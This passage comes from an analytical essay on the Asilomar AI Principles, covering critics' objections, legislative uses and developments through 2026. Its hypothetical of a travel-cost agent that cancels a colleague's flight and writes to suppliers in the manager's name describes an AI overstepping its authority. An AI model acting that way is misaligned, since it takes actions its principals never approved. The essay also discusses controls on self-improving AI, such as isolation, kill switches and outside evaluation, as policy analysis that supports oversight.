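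He considered the objection that publishing the means would help malicious people build dangerous AI. He replied that they would still lack data, and quoted Andrew Ng's view that better algorithms put a competitor ahead by only a year or so. He also thought governments could detect large secret projects by their use of processors, electricity and network bandwidth. To the objection that developers would lose their competitive advantage, he answered that the stakes for humanity outweighed this.

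His proposal would be easier to defend if he separated a system's purpose from how it works. A company could reveal what its recommendation system is designed to maximise without publishing the code, which would address much of his worry about manipulation at a lower risk.

Weld also had doubts about signing. He disliked the wording of many principles and thought some were much more important than others, which the list does not reflect. He signed because he agreed with the list's spirit. Hibbard did not sign because he thought doing so would mean accepting the omission.

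### Delegating decisions

The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, that he was unsure what would violate Principle 16, because humans make AI and so in some sense delegate every decision it makes. He gave the example of a walking robot, whose operator does not choose where each foot lands but has decided to let the machine choose.

Aguirre's example was Google Maps, which once kept estimating his trip at 48 minutes while a mudslide had stopped all the traffic. He could ignore the app and take a roundabout route home because it only gave advice, whereas a software agent acts on its own conclusions. Suppose a manager tells an agent to reduce the company's travel costs, and it cancels a colleague's flight and writes to suppliers in the manager's name. This is consistent with a loose reading of principle 16, because the manager chose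 the objective and chose to delegate. A strict reading would require the manager to approve each step, which would leave little point in having an agent.

Greene asked how anyone can "delegate anything without delegating everything" to a machine that behaves flexibly. A human employee told to "go figure it out" knows not to break the law or spend all the company's money on a small problem. A machine would need to understand these unspoken limits too, so principle 16 depends on principle 10. Yampolskiy made the same connection. He said people want to step in when a machine's decision differs from the one they would have made with enough time and information, and that finding those cases is the unsolved problem of value alignment.

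Approving each step may not keep people in control either. John Havens, who ran an ethics programme for the engineers' association IEEE, thought the most dangerous arrangement was a system that works 99% of the time while a person just watches. Research on systems such as self-driving cars had found that people stop paying attention and then struggle to react when something goes wrong.

### How capable AI might become

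Weld and Yampolskiy both accepted principle 19 but disagreed about what follows from it. Yampolskiy drew on cryptography and complexity theory, where researchers normally assume the worst case. If people prepare for maximally capable AI and turn out to be wrong, he said, they "will still be in great shape".

This is true if the preparation takes few resources. A cryptographer who overestimates an attacker may only end up with a longer key than necessary. But Weld thought that concentrating on superhuman AI would distract people from unemployment and from terrorists using AI, so in his view preparing for it unnecessarily would do real harm. Principle 19 would not help a foundation choose between these views if it could afford only one research programme.

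Weld also thought that the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on what it had the power to do. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, could not hurt anyone, but a far less intelligent program lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. This is a good reason to constrain simple systems, but it does not answer Yampolskiy's point, since a very intelligent system could also have a lot of power.

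Weld had some grounds for suspecting that the principle implied more than it stated. It discourages strong assumptions about upper limits, but not the assumption that AI has none. Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, takes it to mean that assuming no upper limits is safer for now, which is itself a strong assumption. Banavar supported the principle because he did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become, not because of any danger.

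### Strict controls on self-improving AI

Principle 22 applies to systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. The word "designed" could exclude an important case. If engineers use a programming assistant to build its successor, then use the successor to build the next one, each generation helps to improve AI. But the developer could argue that nobody designed the assistant to improve itself, and that people were involved throughout.

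Where the principle does apply, "strict" could mean running the system on isolated computers, having a person approve every change, having outsiders test each new version, or all three. The biologists of 1975 knew roughly what they had to contain, and they were much more specific, matching air locks and showers to particular experiments. Schneider doubted that kill switches or isolation would work on a machine smarter than humans in every respect, although she thought them better than nothing.

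Bartosch and colleagues preferred the wording of principle 22 to that of principle 21, which requires only "efforts" that might fail. But they objected that principle 22 still allows the work to continue, and that neither it nor principle 23 considers a ban. They wanted societies to agree on red lines before anyone built AI with general human abilities. They cited precedents including chemical and biological weapons and CFC coolants, but conceded that people had usually given up such technologies only after they had done damage.

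None of the 23 principles sets a condition for stopping or restarting development, though FLI later proposed such conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* quotes FLI's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely, and "strong public buy-in".

The German authors also wanted to reverse the 90% threshold. At Asilomar, a small minority could keep a restriction off the list. They interpret the EU's precautionary principle as requiring 90% of people to approve a risky technology before anyone develops or uses it. Taken literally, this would block almost any disputed invention. The comparison is also inexact, because the Asilomar vote decided what went on a list, not what anyone was allowed to build.

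### Outside checks, discrimination and machine consciousness

Only principle 8 calls for outside checks, and only in the courts. Principle 6 mentions verification but not who should do it, so developers could test their own systems. Bartosch and colleagues wanted state-controlled archives of source code and training data, and adequate safety assessments before any system went on sale.

Gizmodo pointed out that developers could violate the principles without consequences. Lin thought norms could still work without penalties. He said the United States, for example, observed the treaty against anti-personnel landmines without having signed it. But he told Conn that if norms were the main defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride".

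No principle mentions discrimination, though the references to dignity and rights in principle 11 presumably cover it. The problem was already well known. Bartosch and colleagues cite a 2016 investigation that found evidence of bias against black people in software used in the United States to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Principle 8 would require such software to explain its predictions, but it could do so and still be biased.

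Schneider noticed that the principles also omit machine consciousness. If an AI system could feel, she argued, selling it might amount to slavery, and its behaviour might become either more compassionate or harder to predict. Principle 2 lists the "legal and ethical status" of AI as a research question, but the principles give developers no guidance on what to do in the meantime.

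## Influence on later documents, laws and company conduct

The Future of Life Institute describes the principles as "broadly recognized as formative" for later work on AI ethics and governance. Its *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls them the most widely adopted effort of their kind.

Legislators and campaigners certainly cited the Asilomar principles. People who wrote later guidelines plausibly borrowed from them, but this is hard to trace. It is even harder to show that developers changed their conduct because of the principles.

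### Later guidelines

"The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines" (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 documents containing AI principles or guidelines from around the world, including the Asilomar principles. Companies had written 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. About 88% of the 84 came out after 2016, so the Asilomar list, published in January 2017, was among the earlier ones.

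The three researchers sorted the documents' contents into eleven broad principles. None appears in every document, but five appear in more than half. The Asilomar list touches on each of these five, though the matches in the last column are approximate.

| Principle | Documents out of 84 | Closest Asilomar principles |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 7 and 8 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 14 and 15 |
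| Avoiding harm | 60 | 6 and 17 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 9 |
| Privacy | 47 | 12 and 13 |

The weakest match is on fairness. Other guidelines mostly treat it as a matter of bias and discrimination. The Asilomar list mentions neither, and its principles 14 and 15 are about sharing AI's benefits. None of the eleven categories covers superintelligence, self-improving systems or the upper limits of AI, which are among the most distinctive subjects on the Asilomar list.

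Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center got a similar result in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which compares 36 documents, again including the Asilomar principles. They found eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. Only fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36. The themes are broad. This one includes spreading AI's benefits widely, so a document could qualify without mentioning discrimination.

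Documents that agree on a theme can also disagree about what to do. Jobin and colleagues found that companies mostly proposed technical ways to make AI transparent, while data protection offices and nonprofits mainly proposed audits. The documents also differed on who is responsible, naming developers, designers, institutions or whole industries.

### Why similar lists don't prove influence

Fjeld told the Berkman Klein Center that when the project began, principles were "coming out hot and heavy" from companies, governments and advocacy groups. With so many groups writing about the same technology at once, some overlap was inevitable.

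Shared sources also make FLI's influence hard to trace. FLI built its first draft from existing reports, and Gizmodo named the IEEE and the White House among the bodies that had already tried to write guidelines. Both have documents in the collection of 84. A company whose 2018 principles resemble FLI's may have read FLI's list, the IEEE's, or neither.

Shared wording would be better evidence of influence than shared themes. Among 84 documents, Jobin and colleagues found three with the goal of AI benefiting "as many people as possible", a phrase also used in principle 14. This is weak evidence, though, because the phrase is ordinary and only three documents use it.

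OpenAI's 2018 Charter warns of a late race to build AGI that leaves no time for safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This commitment is similar to principle 5 but much more specific. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, had attended the Asilomar conference the year before. The conference may have influenced them, but it's just as plausible that FLI invited them because they already worried about these risks.

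*Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018) compares 27 proposals, ten of them from industry, including separate sets from DeepMind and Google. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Jeff Dean of Google had both signed FLI's principles, but their employers still wrote their own. FLI's list may well have had more signatures than any other list of AI principles in 2018, but a person's signature does not commit their company's staff, as adopting the principles as company policy would.

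Governments also preferred the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, to those from Asilomar. Forty-two countries adopted the OECD principles in May 2019, and the EU's AI Act later borrowed the OECD's definition of an "AI system" almost word for word. The Asilomar principles seem to have no comparable link to a binding law.

Three research teams, working separately, included the Asilomar principles in their comparative studies, which suggests that people in the field saw them as a standard reference. None of the studies measures influence, so FLI's description of the principles as among the most influential of their kind may be true but is unproven.

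### California endorses the list, then nearly does so again

The clearest official use of the principles was in California, where State Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution in April 2018 supporting them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. Kiley told Techwire that AI would fundamentally disrupt almost every area of policy, and cited the principles' support from the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple, along with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Their signatures seem to have been a large part of the principles' appeal.

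According to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), the resolution passed the Assembly on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August with no votes against it, and the Secretary of State recorded it on 7 September. As a concurrent resolution, it expressed the opinion of the two houses and created no legal duties.

Five years later another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced an almost identical resolution, ACR 96. The analysis for its first hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023), recommends the principles as a guide for decisions on facial recognition, licence-plate readers and social media feeds. It describes them rather loosely, presenting them as putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, which no principle mentions, and quoting Hoover's statement that they include fairness. It also says the resolution does not specifically address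 the existential threat from AI, although principle 21, printed in full on the previous page, names "catastrophic or existential risks".

These slips are small, but they show how easily people can endorse such a list for things that aren't in it. No organisation registered support for or opposition to the resolution. The analysis lists four other AI bills from the same session, on subjects such as an inventory of the state's automated decision systems, but does not connect any of them to the principles.

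The full Assembly adopted ACR 96 by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023, as part of a batch of uncontroversial measures. The legislative record in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) ends nine days later, when the Senate sent the resolution to its Judiciary Committee. The committee took no recorded action, and the final status is "Failed". AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, mistakenly lists the California resolution as enacted on 30 November 2024. The two-year session formally ended that day, so the resolution's expiry may have been recorded as its adoption.

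The record gives no reason for the failure. A general reluctance to endorse AI principles can't explain it, because another resolution on AI principles took effect the day ACR 96 went to the Judiciary Committee. That resolution, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2023), supports the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and commits the legislature to examining and implementing its principles. Perhaps senators saw little point in repeating a statement from 2018 when the White House had a newer document.

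Aguirre also testified to legislators in Vermont in 2021. Testimony is a weaker form of official use than a resolution because it doesn't commit the legislature to anything.

### FLI's letters of 2023 and 2025

FLI made the most prominent later use of the principles. In March 2023, its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter quotes principle 20, which calls for planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and says this level of planning is not happening.

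In the open letter calling for a pause, the principle serves as a standard that the laboratories had failed to meet. But the demand for a pause is new, and accepting the principle does not commit anyone to it. Someone could agree that AI needs commensurate care and still think that a pause would be useless, or that their own company was already careful enough. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Musk signed both texts, while Hassabis signed only the principles.

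A proposed California resolution of May 2023, which CalMatters (2023) records as AJR 6, would have urged the federal government to impose the six-month moratorium. Most of its text came from FLI's letter, including the quotation from principle 20 and the hope for "a long AI summer". It went to the same Assembly committee that approved ACR 96 without dissent two months later, but it never got a vote.

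Both resolutions drew on the same principles, but only AJR 6 asked for something that would have placed a burden on anyone. The 90% threshold at Asilomar similarly made it easier for vague sentences to pass than precise ones. Two resolutions are a small sample, though, and legislators may have ignored AJR 6 for other reasons, including doubts about whether a state should tell the federal government what to do.

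In October 2025, FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The statement does not cite the Asilomar principles and is hard to reconcile with principle 23, which allows people to develop superintelligence as long as it serves widely shared ideals and benefits everyone. A laboratory that sincerely believed it met those conditions could continue under principle 23, but the 2025 statement would require it to stop until it had persuaded scientists and the public.

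This brought FLI much closer to the German scientists who complained in 2018 that the principles never considered a ban.

### Can norms work without penalties?

Lin told Gizmodo in 2017 that people call for legal penalties because they have trouble seeing the value of norms. His example of a norm that works without penalties was the Ottawa Treaty, the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which the United States observed without joining. He said that breaking a norm this strong would bring worldwide condemnation, with political and then economic consequences, and he thought this was enough of a deterrent "so far".

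Even in 2017 the United States reserved the right to use anti-personnel mines on the Korean peninsula. In November 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning them, because they feared Russia more than condemnation. The norm against these mines had held for many years, so Lin was right that norms can restrain countries, but countries set it aside where the mines' military value seemed high.

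Gizmodo raised the same problem for AI. If a company such as Google or Facebook built a system that produced enormous profits but also threatened a catastrophe, condemnation might not bother the company much. A norm works best when breaking it brings a small gain and a large loss of reputation, but with advanced AI the gain could be large and the loss small.

*Ethics of AI* (2021), a review of research on AI principles, describes an experiment on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists. Researchers gave students and professional software developers a series of ethical dilemmas and told some of them to consider the code. This made no detectable difference to their decisions.

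This is evidence against the idea that developers will act differently after reading a list. It is weaker evidence against Lin's argument, because the participants answered in private, where nobody could condemn them. Landmine norms depended on other governments, journalists and campaigners watching for violations. The Asilomar principles could work this way only if outsiders could tell when a company had broken one, and the vague wording makes that difficult.

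### Race avoidance since 2025

Under Principle 5, teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. In September 2026 Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). All four had been at Asilomar, and FLI lists Hassabis and Musk as signatories of the principles.

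On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs argue that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

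The companies' antitrust risk may depend on what they cooperate about. If they agree on a safety test, each can still release products as soon as they pass. An agreement to slow down would give customers less than competition would have, and preventing that is a central purpose of antitrust law. Principle 5 mentions only safety standards, so it fits an agreement on testing better. In practice the two kinds of agreement can be hard to tell apart, since a demanding test also delays releases.

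The German scientists warned in 2018 that cooperation between rivals could put researchers in legal danger. The lawsuit makes that worry look reasonable, but it does not settle whether such cooperation is illegal. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

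Amodei heads a laboratory and is asking for binding law, so whatever his motives, he presumably does not expect voluntary cooperation to be enough. This is some evidence against relying on principle 5 alone, but very little evidence that the principle influenced anyone, since people who feared an AI race in 2017 had plenty of new reasons to fear one by 2026.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. The talks require consensus, a higher bar than the 90% threshold at Asilomar, so any government can block a treaty, including governments that are building the weapons.

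In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report back by 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by the same year. In December 2024 the General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold more consultations in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. By the end of 2025 there was still no treaty.

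The war in Ukraine shows the harm in waiting. Each side jams the radio link between the other's drones and their pilots, so each has an incentive to build drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. This can happen even if neither side wants an arms race. Weld had predicted that each side in such a race would deny taking part. Principle 18 offers no way to check such denials because it sets no limit that a country could be observed exceeding. A treaty would need such limits, which makes it much harder to agree on.

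### AI that helps to build AI

Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve themselves. Such systems were a distant prospect in 2017, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. With this target, OpenAI could not easily argue that principle 22 did not apply because self-improvement was an accident.

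OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a relevant safeguard. Its category for AI self-improvement includes a "critical" level, set at roughly the point where AI research becomes fully automatic. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The company is therefore working towards something close to the level at which its own policy would make it stop, and it judges for itself whether a model has reached that level.

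Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that covers both observed and expected acceleration. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof of rapid self-improvement, because by then a company may have little time left to respond.

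Anthropic's safeguards include some outside scrutiny. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed probably came from AI help with the research. It also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

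That is a good argument for outside assessment, which principle 22 does not require. But Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. The reason is plausible, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

Amodei's plan for legislation includes a more concrete control, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. An inspector could check whether a company had waited that long without first having to decide what counts as "strict" controls.
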